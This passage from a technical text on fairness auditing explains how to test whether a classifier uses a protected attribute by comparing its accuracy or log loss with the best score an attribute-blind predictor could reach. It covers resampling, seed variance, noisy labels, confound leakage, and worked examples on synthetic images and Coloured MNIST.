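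The right unit to resample depends on how the data arose and what the ceiling describes. Huang and Yang resampled whole browsing runs in the internet traffic they collected, because connections from the same run are related. If a ceiling describes patients across many hospitals, the auditor should resample hospitals. This works poorly with only three or four hospitals, however many patients each contributes.

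### Differences between training runs

Training the same kind of network twice usually gives slightly different results because the starting values and the order of the training cases are random. So researchers often train many networks with different random seeds and report an interval around the average score. For example, Lu and colleagues trained each network 100 times on the synthetic task and reported 83.4% ± 0.1 for their best correction.

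Such an interval describes how much the training runs differ, but not how much the score would change with other test cases. For one network with an accuracy near 83.4%, the choice of images alone gives a test on 2,000 new images an uncertainty of about ±1.6 points. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the choice of test items the dominant source of uncertainty in benchmark scores.

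Suppose an auditor tests 100 blind networks on the same 200 synthetic images. On average, 67 of the images have an ambiguous $\sigma_A$, but about 6% of such test sets would have 56 or fewer. With 56, the networks get the other 144 images right and, on average, guess half of the 56 correctly, so their average accuracy is 86%. If they guess independently, the 95% interval for the average over the 100 networks is about ±0.4 points. The whole interval is well above the 83.3% ceiling, although none of the networks uses $\sigma_B$.

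Differences between runs can still be important. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tests language models on 1,000 questions, they were about twice as large as the uncertainty from the choice of questions. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) separates the performance of one trained model from that of a training procedure. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular hospital's classifier uses age needs only the performance of that one model. To judge a training method, the auditor has to account for both the differences between runs and the choice of test images. This is easy with synthetic data, since each network can have its own new set of test images.

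Testing several seeds and keeping the best one brings back the problem of choosing among models. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Jordan that seeds that scored better on one test set did no better on average on a second.

### Balanced accuracy and unequal classes

The binomial test is for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives a small class as much weight as a large one, even though the accuracy estimate for the small class is much noisier.

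Suppose a synthetic test set has 100 images from group 1 and 1,900 from group 2. The ceiling on balanced accuracy is still 83.3%, and a predictor can reach it by answering "group 2" whenever $\sigma_A$ is ambiguous. This rule gets all of group 2 right and, on average, two-thirds of group 1. To keep false alarms below 5% for this rule, the auditor has to require at least 75 right answers in group 1, or a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With 1,000 images in each group, 84.8% would be enough.

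When the classes are equal in size, balanced and plain accuracy are the same, and the auditor can use the binomial test. Fixing the class sizes makes the number of correct answers slightly less variable than it would be under a binomial distribution, so the test is a little conservative. With unequal classes, the auditor can discard cases from the larger class at random, or keep them all and use the bootstrap, resampling each class separately.

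The bootstrap is only approximate, and it needs more data for balanced accuracy than for plain accuracy. André and colleagues measured how often 95% intervals contained the true value across 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. One of the most common bootstrap methods came close to 95% with about 50 cases for plain accuracy, but needed about 150 for balanced accuracy. With 50 cases, 18 of its 23 worst failures for balanced accuracy involved classes of unequal size. The exact binomial interval for plain accuracy was too wide rather than too narrow, which is safer for an auditor because it makes them less likely to wrongly conclude that a classifier uses the protected attribute.

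### When the ceiling is an estimate

So far, the auditor has known the ceiling exactly. On real data it is usually an estimate, which could be too low by chance. A simple solution is to calculate a lower bound for the classifier's true accuracy and an upper bound for the ceiling. The auditor then concludes that the classifier exceeds the ceiling only if the lower bound is above the upper bound. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (2023) uses a similar comparison to check whether a classifier beats chance.

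If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the auditor estimates both quantities from the same people.

For the ceiling, the auditor can use the error bounds of Ishida and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 exact soft labels give an estimate of 83.3%. With their margin of 2.2 points, the upper bound is 85.5%. With 2,000 independent test cases, the result depends on the score as follows:

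| Score | Lower bound on true accuracy | Above 83.3%, if that is the exact ceiling? | Above the upper bound of 85.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 84.4% | Yes | No |
| 88% | 86.5% | Yes | Yes |

If the ceiling were known to be 83.3%, a score of 86% would be strong evidence that the classifier exceeds it, but this ceiling is too uncertain to support that conclusion. More test cases alone would not help much, because even a perfectly measured accuracy of 86% is only half a point above the ceiling's upper bound, so the auditor would also need more soft labels.

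Ishida and colleagues give another bound for soft labels whose random errors average out to zero, but it also requires knowing which class is truly more likely in each case. Its margin is twice as large, about 4.3 points for 1,000 cases. The upper bound on the ceiling would then be 87.6%, and a score of 88% would no longer be enough.

These margins cover only random error. If annotators are systematically too unsure, as they were with the shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimated ceiling is too low. Labeling more cases would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate, making it more likely that we wrongly conclude the classifier uses the protected attribute.

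## Reading a score above, at or below the ceiling

When a score is too high to be due to chance, the auditor still has to find out what raised it. The synthetic images are useful because both ceilings are known exactly. With ranges of 1 to 4 and 3 to 6, a network that uses only $\sigma_A$ can reach at most 83.3%, and one that also uses $\sigma_B$, which represents the protected attribute, can reach at most 94.4%.

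### Published scores on the synthetic images

Lu and colleagues corrected their networks by inserting a layer that works on one batch of training images at a time. The layer estimates how each feature changes with $\sigma_B$, assuming a straight-line relation, and subtracts that part. They tried the correction in one place near the end of the network, and also throughout the network. For comparison, they tried batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales features without reference to $\sigma_B$. The table shows balanced accuracy, followed by the dcor² between the features and $\sigma_B$:

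| Network | 200 images per batch | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% / 0.399 | 94.1% / 0.464 | 94.1% / 0.479 |
| Batch normalization | 93.2% / 0.331 | 93.5% / 0.289 | 93.6% / 0.273 |
| Corrected near the end | 90.7% / 0.189 | 86.7% / 0.043 | 82.4% / 0.028 |
| Corrected throughout | 89.5% / 0.181 | 82.8% / 0.017 | 83.4% / 0.003 |

The ordinary network gained 10.8 of the 11.1 points that $\sigma_B$ can add. Its 94.1% accuracy was measured on the training data, but memorisation probably contributed little, because the score barely varied over 100 runs at each batch size and stayed just below the full ceiling.

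The size of an excess has a precise meaning. Let *f* be the classifier and *h* any blind predictor. Whenever *f* is right, either *h* is right too or the two give different answers, so

$$P(f \text{ right}) \;\le\; P(h \text{ right}) + P(f \ne h) \;\le\; c + P(f \ne h).$$

A classifier that exceeds the ceiling by 10.8 points must therefore disagree with every blind predictor on at least 10.8% of cases. For the ordinary network, that is about 215 of the 2,000 images. This is a minimum, and the attribute may have affected many more answers.

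The networks that scored between the two ceilings kept some of the benefit of $\sigma_B$. If the one that scored 89.5% got every image with a clear $\sigma_A$ right, it must also have got 78% of the images right where only $\sigma_B$ reveals the group. A blind network would get 50% of those right, and one that used $\sigma_B$ fully would get them all right, so the correction removed a little less than half of the benefit. This is probably because 200 images give only a rough estimate of how each feature changes with $\sigma_B$, so the layer subtracts the wrong amount.

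With 2,000 images per batch (the whole dataset), the network that was corrected throughout scored 83.4%, and its accuracy and dcor² together are good evidence that it hardly used $\sigma_B$. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because the network that was corrected only near the end scored lower, at 82.4%, but had about nine times as much dcor².

Vento and colleagues replaced the separate estimate for each batch with one that the network learns gradually from all of them. On the same images, their method performed about equally well at every batch size, while Lu and colleagues' method did much worse with 200 images per batch. However, Vento and colleagues took the results for the ordinary network and the older method from the 2021 paper, so the 94.1% in both papers is a single finding.

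Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,048 new images and 100 runs per setting. Their ordinary network scored 93.8%, about 10.5 points above the ceiling. Their method, R-MDN, updates its estimate of the effect of $\sigma_B$ with each new batch and works with batches as small as two images. Its average score was within 1.2 points of the ceiling at each of the five batch sizes they reported, and dcor² within each group was at most 0.019.

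### Finding the cause of a high score

Memorisation, leaked test data or an undeclared feature can raise a score as much as the protected attribute does. On the synthetic images, an auditor can often distinguish these causes by looking at which images the network gets right. The table shows five invented networks on 1,800 test images:

| Network | $\sigma_A$ clear (1,200) | Only $\sigma_B$ clear (400) | Neither clear (200) | Score |
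|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, at the ceiling | 1,200 | 200 | 100 | 83.3% |
| Uses $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ fully | 1,200 | 400 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Blind, but knows the labels of two-thirds of the ambiguous images | 1,200 | 333 | 167 | 94.4% |
| Uses only $\sigma_B$ | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 83.3% |
| Uses both, but misreads a fifth of the images with clear $\sigma_A$ | 960 | 400 | 100 | 81.1% |

Two of the networks score 94.4%, but one of them never uses $\sigma_B$. It might have seen copies of the test images in training, or the image files might contain a marker that reveals the group. The last column of images shows which network this is. Neither variable is clear in those images, so $\sigma_B$ cannot help, and 167 right answers out of 200 must have another source.

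The same check works on real data if the auditor can find cases where the attribute would not help. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, the best rule for the 900 younger ones gets 800 right, or 88.9%, and knowing that they are younger does not improve on this. If a classifier reliably scored 95% on younger patients, it must be using something besides the spot and the age group. For the same reason, the protected attribute cannot fully explain a score above the full ceiling.

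New test cases help to rule out memorisation and leaked data, but a classifier that uses the attribute keeps its advantage only if the attribute is linked to the label in the same way in those cases. Suppose the auditor tests an HIV classifier at a second hospital where patients and controls are the same age. A classifier that relied on age would lose its advantage there, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the advantage came from memorisation.

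#### A ceiling that is too low

Sometimes a blind classifier scores above the ceiling because the ceiling was set too low. This has happened in research on predicting where people will go next. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential calculation from the phone records of 50,000 people, which put the highest possible accuracy at 93%. Another team used the method on a larger dataset and got a ceiling of 88%, but then reported 91% accuracy with a simple prediction model.

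Kulkarni and colleagues tested seven kinds of model on location data from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing. Recurrent neural networks, which can carry information forward from much earlier in a sequence, exceeded the ceilings for these datasets. The method for calculating the ceilings estimates the unpredictability of people's movements from how well their location records compress. Kulkarni and colleagues found that this method misses connections between places far apart in the sequence. It therefore overestimates unpredictability and makes the ceiling too low.

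The networks had used only the location history, which is the information the ceiling was meant to cover. This suggests that any audit could include a control model, trained on only the legitimate signal and tested on new cases. If the control model also beats the ceiling, the ceiling is too low. On the synthetic images, the auditor could erase the $\sigma_B$ spot from every image and train the network again. If the program had drawn a separate $\sigma_A$ for each signal spot, for example, the new network could still reach about 94%, and the auditor would learn that the 83.3% ceiling was too low. A control model that stays below the ceiling is less conclusive, because the model may simply be weak.

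When the ceiling is estimated, the auditor should also check that the soft labels and the test labels come from the same process. A mismatch between them explained the apparent violation that Ishida and colleagues found with shrunken photographs. In a separate experiment with pictures of clothing, both kinds of label came from the same annotators, and the network's error rate was 3.9%, above the estimated Bayes error of 3.5%, as it should be.

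#### An undeclared feature

An undeclared feature is hard to distinguish from the protected attribute if the two nearly always occur together. If the hospital in the example scanned all 100 older patients on a separate machine, a classifier could score 90% by recognising either old age or the machine.

To tell whether the classifier recognises age or the machine, the auditor needs cases where the two would lead to different diagnoses. If the hospital rescanned 50 of the older patients on the ordinary machine, a classifier that recognises age would still score 90%, while one that recognises the machine would misdiagnose those 50 and score 85%.

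Shah and colleagues could change the attribute directly because it had its own place in the image. After training, they dimmed the $\sigma_B$ spot in the test images step by step until it was gone. The ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply. BR-Net and the method of Vento and colleagues were robust to the dimming at first but failed when the spot was absent, while R-MDN's accuracy stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that the ordinary network used the spot. The evidence is slightly less clear for the other methods, since an image with no spot is unlike any of their training images.

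#### Corrections that add the attribute

Trying to remove an attribute from the data can make it easier for a classifier to use. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) study a common procedure that predicts each feature from the confounder with a straight line, subtracts the prediction, and trains a classifier on what is left. As an extreme test, they used the label itself as the confounder. On data about whether bank customers would open a term deposit, the AUC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although removing the label should have made it harder to predict.

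For example, suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 or 0, has an average of 0.50 among men and 0.52 among women. Subtracting each group's average leaves men with values of 0.50 and −0.50, and women with 0.48 and −0.52. The original two values were almost unrelated to sex, but each of the four new values occurs only among men or only among women. A decision tree can use such small differences.

To detect the leak, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before correcting it, which destroyed any real relation to the label. With the shuffled features, the AUC was 0.52 without the correction and 0.98 with it, so the correction had supplied the information. Shuffling missed the leak in one of their simulations, but they found it by training a model on only the part that the correction subtracts. That model predicted the outcome better than the original features did. With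 weaker confounders, they saw signs of a leak in five of ten datasets.

A classifier that benefits from such a leak does use the attribute, so the ceiling test would correctly flag it. But the remedy is to change the correction. Leaving the attribute out of the original inputs would not help, because the correction needs it.

This matters for the synthetic images too, since the correction layers of Lu and colleagues and Shah and colleagues take $\sigma_B$ as an input even at prediction time. When Shah and colleagues ran the older method with batches of two images, dcor² within the groups rose to 0.98 and 1.00, compared with about 0.4 for the ordinary network. Two images are far too few to estimate the effect of $\sigma_B$, so the layer probably subtracted a multiple of $\sigma_B$ from each feature that was so wrong that the result was mostly $\sigma_B$ itself.

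### Uses of the attribute that the test misses

On the synthetic images, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ have the same ranges, so a classifier that judges only by $\sigma_B$ also scores 83.3%. Its decisions depend entirely on the protected attribute, yet it gets the score the auditor would expect from the best blind network.

The results with two-image batches may be a real example of something similar. A dcor² of 1 means the features are a straight-line function of $\sigma_B$, and no predictor can exceed 83.3% accuracy from $\sigma_B$ alone. The published accuracy differed from that ceiling by 8.1 points, but the direction was not given. If the features contained almost nothing but $\sigma_B$, the networks probably scored about 75%, and the test would have passed them.

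The last network in the table of invented examples also passes, with 81.1%, because it loses more accuracy from misreading $\sigma_A$ than it gains from $\sigma_B$.

Both of these classifiers exceed the blind ceiling when scored only on the 600 images with an ambiguous $\sigma_A$. The ceiling there is 50%, and each classifier gets 500 of the images right, or 83.3%. Mistakes on the clear images hid this excess in the overall score. The auditor should choose the subset before seeing the results.

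Some uses of an attribute can't be detected from accuracy, even within a subset. Suppose a lender considers applicants with identical permitted records, split evenly between two protected groups. In one group 90% repay, and in the other 60% do. The best guess for everyone is "will repay", which is right 75% of the time. Knowing the group doesn't change that guess, so the blind ceiling and the full ceiling are both 75%.

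The lender could still use the group to set interest rates, charging more to people from the group with the lower repayment rate, without changing accuracy. If the lender rejected everyone in that group, accuracy would fall to 65%, because most of them would have repaid. The more harmful use of the attribute would therefore give the lower score.

### A version of the test for probabilities

If a classifier reports probabilities, the auditor can evaluate those instead of only its best guesses. The usual measure is *log loss*, which for each case is $\log_2(1/q)$, where *q* is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 100% gives a loss of 0. Lower loss is better, so the limit on a blind predictor is a floor rather than a ceiling.

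For a given legitimate signal *s*, the lowest expected loss comes from reporting the true probabilities $P(y \mid s)$. That lowest loss is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain it is. Averaging over *s* gives a floor for every blind predictor:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] \;\ge\; H(Y \mid S).$$

A predictor that may also use the attribute *A* has the lower floor $H(Y \mid S, A)$. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information,

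$$I(Y; A \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid S, A),$$

which is the most that the attribute can reduce the expected loss. It is above zero whenever the attribute changes the probability of a label for some value of *s*, even if the best guess stays the same. In the lending example, the blind floor is 0.81 bits and the full floor is 0.72 bits. A lender whose average loss was reliably below 0.81 must have used something besides the permitted record.

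The label is completely uncertain for the third of the synthetic images with an ambiguous $\sigma_A$ and certain for the rest, so the blind floor is 1/3 bit. With both variables, only a ninth of the images remain uncertain, so the full floor is 1/9 bit. A predictor that uses the attribute can therefore go up to 2/9 bit below the blind floor.

This version also fails to detect the classifier that uses only $\sigma_B$, whose lowest possible loss is also 1/3 bit. Restricting the test to ambiguous images again detects it, because the blind floor on those images is 1 bit and the classifier can still achieve 1/3 bit.

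Log loss adds a weakness because it heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose a network uses both variables fully and gets 94.4% of images right, but reports 99% confidence in every answer. Its average loss is 0.38 bits, above the blind floor of 0.33, so it passes the log-loss test while clearly failing the accuracy test. The auditor can fix this by recalibrating the probabilities on separate cases. Giving every answer a probability of 94.4% would reduce the loss to 0.31 bits, below the floor. Recalibration cannot make a blind classifier use the attribute, because it changes only the probabilities attached to the classifier's answers.

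Log loss also has a theoretical argument in its favor. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of extra information as the amount by which it lowers the best achievable expected loss. It requires that this benefit not increase when someone merges outcomes that the extra information does not help to tell apart. With three or more classes, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from a change of units. When a predictor already has the legitimate signal $S$, the corresponding measure is $I(Y; A \mid S)$.

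Accuracy can violate the requirement. Suppose a disease has two subtypes, and half of the patients with a certain permitted signal are older:

| Patients | Subtype 1 | Subtype 2 | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Younger | 10% | 10% | 80% |

"Healthy" is the best single answer for both age groups, so the ceiling is 60% with or without age. If the classifier only has to distinguish ill from healthy, the best answer for older patients becomes "ill", and age raises the ceiling from 60% to 70%. Merging the subtypes makes age appear useful, although age doesn't help predict which subtype a patient has. The mutual information between age and diagnosis is 0.12 bits in both cases. An auditor who has only the classifier's answers may therefore benefit from merging some classes and rerunning the accuracy test.

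With two classes, many measures meet the requirement of Jiao and colleagues, including the gain in accuracy, so their argument gives no reason to prefer log loss for a yes-or-no decision. The practical reason to prefer log loss is that it can detect changes in probability that don't change the best guess.

### Why the closest score isn't always the best

The papers on synthetic images treat the ceiling as a target. Lu and colleagues note in their table of results that "closer to 83.3% is better", which makes a network that scores 80.0% as good as one that scores 86.7%. But only the higher score shows that a network used something besides $\sigma_A$. The lower score may come from a blind network that reads $\sigma_A$ badly, or from a network that also uses $\sigma_B$.

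Shah and colleagues build this standard into their measures. For a network that has finished training on *S* stages, they calculate

$$\text{ACCd} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \left|R_{S,i} - A_i\right|,$$

where $R_{S,i}$ is the final network's accuracy on stage *i* and $A_i$ is the blind ceiling for that stage. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a stage where the network is 10 points too high counts the same as one where it is 10 points too low.

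In the dataset where the $\sigma_B$ spot moves across the image, the blind ceiling is 75% and the full ceiling is 87.5%. The ordinary network's ACCd was 0.124, close to the maximum of 0.125 that $\sigma_B$ could add. This suggests that the network scored about 87.4% and used $\sigma_B$ almost fully, but ACCd would also be 0.124 if it had scored 62.6%.

Shah and colleagues also measured how far each network's accuracy was from the ceiling on the *next* stage, before training on it. The ordinary network's deviation was 0.250. A score that far above the ceiling would be 100%, which is far above even the full ceiling, so the network must have scored about 50%, no better than guessing. R-MDN's deviation of 0.238 must also be mostly a shortfall, and corresponds to a score of about 51%. Shah and colleagues count this as the better result and conclude that R-MDN learned features free of the confounder.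 But $\sigma_A$ stayed in the same place throughout, so a network that relied only on $\sigma_A$ should have been largely unaffected when the other spot moved.

Other results in the paper are ambiguous for the same reason. In the dataset where both sets of ranges shift, an ordinary convolutional network was an average of 28 points from the blind ceilings, and a vision transformer was 11 points away. The transformer may have used $\sigma_B$ less, or it may have been worse at reading both variables. In the dataset where only the $\sigma_B$ ranges shift, networks trained separately on each stage with Lu and colleagues' method were an average of 25 points away. Since $\sigma_B$ could add at most 18.75 points, those networks must have been below the ceiling on some stages. Yet Shah and colleagues attribute the other methods' distance from the ceiling to their use of the confounder.

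Averaging scores over runs can hide even more, because runs above the ceiling cancel out runs below it. In the repeat of the original experiment, the method of Vento and colleagues had a deviation of 0.23 ± 1.36 points over 100 runs with batches of 256. That 95% interval is too wide for an average of absolute deviations, because the standard error of 100 non-negative numbers cannot exceed their average. So the researchers seem to have averaged the scores first and then taken the absolute value of the deviation. The interval implies that the runs had a standard deviation of about 7 points. The result would have looked much the same if half of the networks had scored 90%, far above the ceiling, and the other half 76%.

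Reporting the signed difference between accuracy and the ceiling for each run and stage would avoid these problems. For the ordinary network in the moving-spot experiment, the difference would probably be +12.4 points on the stages it had trained on and −25 points on those it had not yet trained on.

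## Correcting for noisy labels

If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a perfect classifier scores only 90%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. Label noise also changes the blind ceiling. An auditor who estimates the ceiling from the same records used to score the classifier, for example by counting identical rows, doesn't need to correct for noise. A correction is needed when one of the two figures is based on true labels and the other on recorded labels.

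### Random flips

Suppose there are two classes, and each recorded label is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of anything else about the case. A classifier that gives the true label with probability *r* matches the record either when both are right or when both are wrong, since with two classes there is only one wrong answer. Its score is therefore

$$r(1-e) + (1-r)\,e = e + r(1-2e).$$

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the same rule for the probability of a label. As long as *e* is below 50%, the likelier class stays the likelier one, so the best blind predictor is still the best, and its accuracy follows the same formula:

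$$c_{\text{noisy}} = e + c(1-2e).$$

On the synthetic images, where *c* is 83.3%, noise of 10% lowers the blind ceiling to 76.7% and the accuracy of a network that makes full use of $\sigma_B$ from 94.4% to 85.6%. The gap shrinks from 11.1 points to 8.9. By the earlier power calculation, the auditor then needs about 125 test images to detect this network instead of 53, or a little over two noisy images for each perfectly labelled one. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) calculate this ratio and find that it can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates.

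With more than two classes, a wrong prediction and a wrong label are often different classes. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines symmetric noise for *K* classes as label errors spread equally across the other classes. Under that definition, the ceiling becomes $(1-e)c + e(1-c)/(K-1)$. With ten classes, a clean ceiling $c$ of 83.3% and a noise rate $e$ of 10%, the ceiling is 75.2%.

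If labels are flipped at random, no classifier can score above 1 − *e* on new cases except by luck. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct and treats any score much above that as agreement with the labellers' mistakes. The estimate comes from 197 clips judged by one listener, three of whose verdicts were wrong. The best model scored 86.1%, so the exact limit hardly matters there, but it would matter to an auditor testing a classifier that beats the best attribute-blind accuracy by two or three points.

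### Mixing clean and noisy labels

An auditor who knows the clean ceiling may forget that the test labels are noisy, and so miss networks that use $\sigma_B$. On the synthetic images, the score of the network that fully uses $\sigma_B$ drops by almost 0.9 points for each percentage point of label noise *e*. At *e* = 12.5% it falls to the clean ceiling of 83.3%, and from there on the network passes the test. Networks that use $\sigma_B$ less pass at lower noise levels. One with a true accuracy of 89.5% passes once the noise reaches 7.8%, and one with a true accuracy of 86% passes once it reaches 3.7%.

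The opposite mistake, estimating the ceiling from noisier labels than those used for testing, leads to false accusations. An auditor trying to be careful might estimate the ceiling from thousands of ordinary records, then ask experts to correct the labels of a small test set. If 10% of the labels in the ordinary records are wrong, the estimated ceiling is 76.7%, but a blind network can score 83.3% on the corrected labels. The binomial test would wrongly flag this network about 73% of the time with 200 test images, and almost every time with 2,000.

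The auditor can convert either number, since a recorded score *x* corresponds to a true accuracy of $(x-e)/(1-2e)$, but usually nobody knows *e* exactly.

Suppose the auditor knows only that *e* is between 5% and 15%. The blind ceiling on the synthetic images is then between 73.3% and 80%. To avoid wrongly flagging a blind network, the auditor has to use 80%, the ceiling for the lowest plausible noise rate, which makes the test much weaker. If the noise is really 15%, a network that fully uses $\sigma_B$ scores 81.1%, and detecting an excess of 1.1 points with 80% power takes about 7,900 test images. About 185 would be enough if the auditor knew that *e* was 15%. If the auditor knew only that *e* was at least 3%, the safe ceiling would be 81.3%, which is above the network's score, so no test set would be large enough.

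### Errors that are not random

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. In TamilEOT's sample, 0.7% of the labels were wrong where its two sources of labels agreed, compared with 6.5% where they disagreed. Such patterns can matter as much as the overall rate. In each row below, exactly 10% of the labels on the synthetic images are wrong:

| Which labels are wrong | Blind ceiling | Full ceiling |
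|---|---|---|
| A random 10% of all images | 76.7% | 85.6% |
| 20% of group 2, recorded as group 1 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| A random 30% of images with an ambiguous $\sigma_A$ | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| 60% of group 2 images with an ambiguous $\sigma_A$ | 93.3% | 93.3% |

An auditor who used the formula for random flips would set the ceiling at 76.7% in all four cases and could wrongly accuse a blind network of using the attribute in the last three. In the third row, the label errors fall on images where a blind network was already guessing, so they don't lower its accuracy. In the last row, the errors make "group 1" the best answer for every ambiguous image, which is why $\sigma_B$ adds no accuracy.

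One-sided errors can also change which prediction is best. If doctors record 20% of ill patients as healthy, a patient with a 60% chance of being ill has only a 48% chance of being recorded as ill. The best prediction is then "ill" for the true label but "healthy" for the recorded one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that, except in very special circumstances, a classifier designed to do best on contaminated labels does not do best on true ones.

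An auditor who knows the overall rate of label errors, *e*, but not their pattern can still bound a blind predictor's accuracy. When a predictor matches a recorded label, either it also matches the true label or the record is wrong. A blind predictor can therefore match at most a share *c* + *e* of recorded labels, whatever the errors depend on. Here that is 93.3%, and the last row of the table reaches it. This ceiling is safe but often too high to be useful. With random flips, even the network that fully uses $\sigma_B$ is almost 8 points below it. Lam and Stork also derive bounds for the case where the labeller's errors and the classifier's are related.

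### Errors that depend on the protected attribute

Imagine 1,000 patients, half of them ill and half of them women, with illness equally common in both sexes. Every scan shows plainly whether the patient is ill, but doctors overlook the disease in 60% of the women who have it:

| Patients | Recorded as ill | Recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill men | 250 | 0 |
| Ill women | 100 | 150 |
| Healthy men | 0 | 250 |
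| Healthy women | 0 | 250 |

Of the 500 patients whose scans show the disease, the records list 350 as ill. A blind predictor therefore does best by labelling all 500 ill, which matches 350 records. It also matches the records of the 500 healthy patients, so the blind ceiling on recorded labels is 85% (850 of 1,000). A classifier that also recognises sex can reach 90% by labelling every woman healthy. It matches the records of 250 men with the disease, 150 women with the disease whom the records list as healthy, and the 500 healthy patients.

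The ceiling test works correctly here, since a classifier can score 90% only by using sex. But the scores are a bad way to choose between the two classifiers. Measured against the patients' true condition, the blind predictor is 100% accurate, while the one that uses sex is 75% accurate and misses every ill woman.

If doctors overlooked the disease in only 30% of ill women, "ill" would be the best prediction for ill patients of either sex. The accuracy ceiling would then be 92.5% with or without knowledge of a patient's sex, so the accuracy test could not detect whether a classifier used it. The log-loss version still could, because the lowest achievable loss would be 0.30 bits without sex and 0.22 bits with it.

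That result depends on scans showing for certain whether a patient is ill. When a scan is uncertain, a lower rate of labelling errors is enough to make the attribute useful. If doctors overlook the disease in 25% of ill women, a woman whose scan suggests a 60% chance of illness has a 45% chance of being recorded as ill, compared with 60% for a man with the same scan. A classifier that recognises sex will match the records more often by answering "healthy" for her and "ill" for him.

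When one group's labels are noisier, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how easily a network can recognise the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* describes an experiment with 11 combinations of medical dataset and protected attribute. The researchers recorded a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained networks on these labels, and tested them on the original ones. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a classifier's AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, as with sex in photographs of the retina (0.64). The losses appeared where the group was easier to recognise, mainly in chest X-rays, and mostly affected the mislabelled group. A network that can't tell the groups apart has to apply the same rule to both, so the other group's correct labels help to offset the wrong ones.

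### Errors that other features predict

The same arithmetic can produce a false alarm. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and does worse in some languages. Suppose we replace the 500 women in the table with 500 patients from a second hospital, where the model misses 60% of illnesses because of the reports' language. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own traces in the images, so a classifier that recognises the scanner can score 90% against a ceiling of 85% without using anyone's sex.

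The auditor can check this by testing each hospital separately. On recorded labels, the ceiling is 100% at the first hospital and 80% at the second, and the classifier's accuracy equals the ceiling at both. Its whole advantage therefore came from identifying the hospital. But if one hospital treated mostly women, the auditor would again need cases that show whether the classifier was using the hospital or the patient's sex.

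Machine-made labels cause a less obvious version of this problem. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) trained a network to outline the bones and discs of the neck in MRI scans. They scored its outlines by Dice, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. On 76 scans, the network's outlines scored 0.897 against experts' outlines but 0.973 against a second network's. Both networks had learned partly from the same experts' work, and the researchers conclude that the networks shared systematic errors.

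An auditor who calculated the ceiling from the experts' labels and the classifier's score from the machine's could easily mistake those extra 8 points for the use of a protected attribute. Juni and colleagues did not have the program that produced the dataset's published machine labels, so they built a substitute. Still, anyone who trains on the expert labels of such a dataset and tests on its machine labels should expect some inflation in the score.

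### Coloured MNIST

In a well-known experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately added label noise to limit how accurate a predictor that ignores colour could be. They gave the MNIST handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second, and only 10% in the test set.

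The digit's shape is the legitimate signal, and colour stands in for the protected attribute. Shape reveals the original label almost perfectly, so the blind ceiling is 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 75%. Across the two training sets, colour alone matches the label 85% of the time. Adding shape doesn't improve on this, because colour is more reliable whenever the two disagree. The full ceiling for new images like those in training is therefore also 85%.

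| Network | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network's training score is 12.4 points above the blind ceiling, but colour cannot explain the whole gap, because the score is also 2.4 points above the full ceiling. The network must have memorised some of the flipped labels. The test score is better evidence that it uses colour. A network that relied on shape would do equally well on the training and test images, and one that relied only on colour would get 10% of the test images right. The ordinary network got 17.1% right, which is what a network would score if it followed colour in about 89% of the cases where colour and shape disagreed.

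Invariant risk minimization tries to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every training set. A network trained this way scored below the ceiling on both sets of images, so the ceiling test can't show whether it used colour. Its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, while that of the greyscale network, whose input had no colour, fell by only 0.5. This is weak evidence that the invariant network still used colour, because its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge from a separate analysis that the network is not perfectly invariant.

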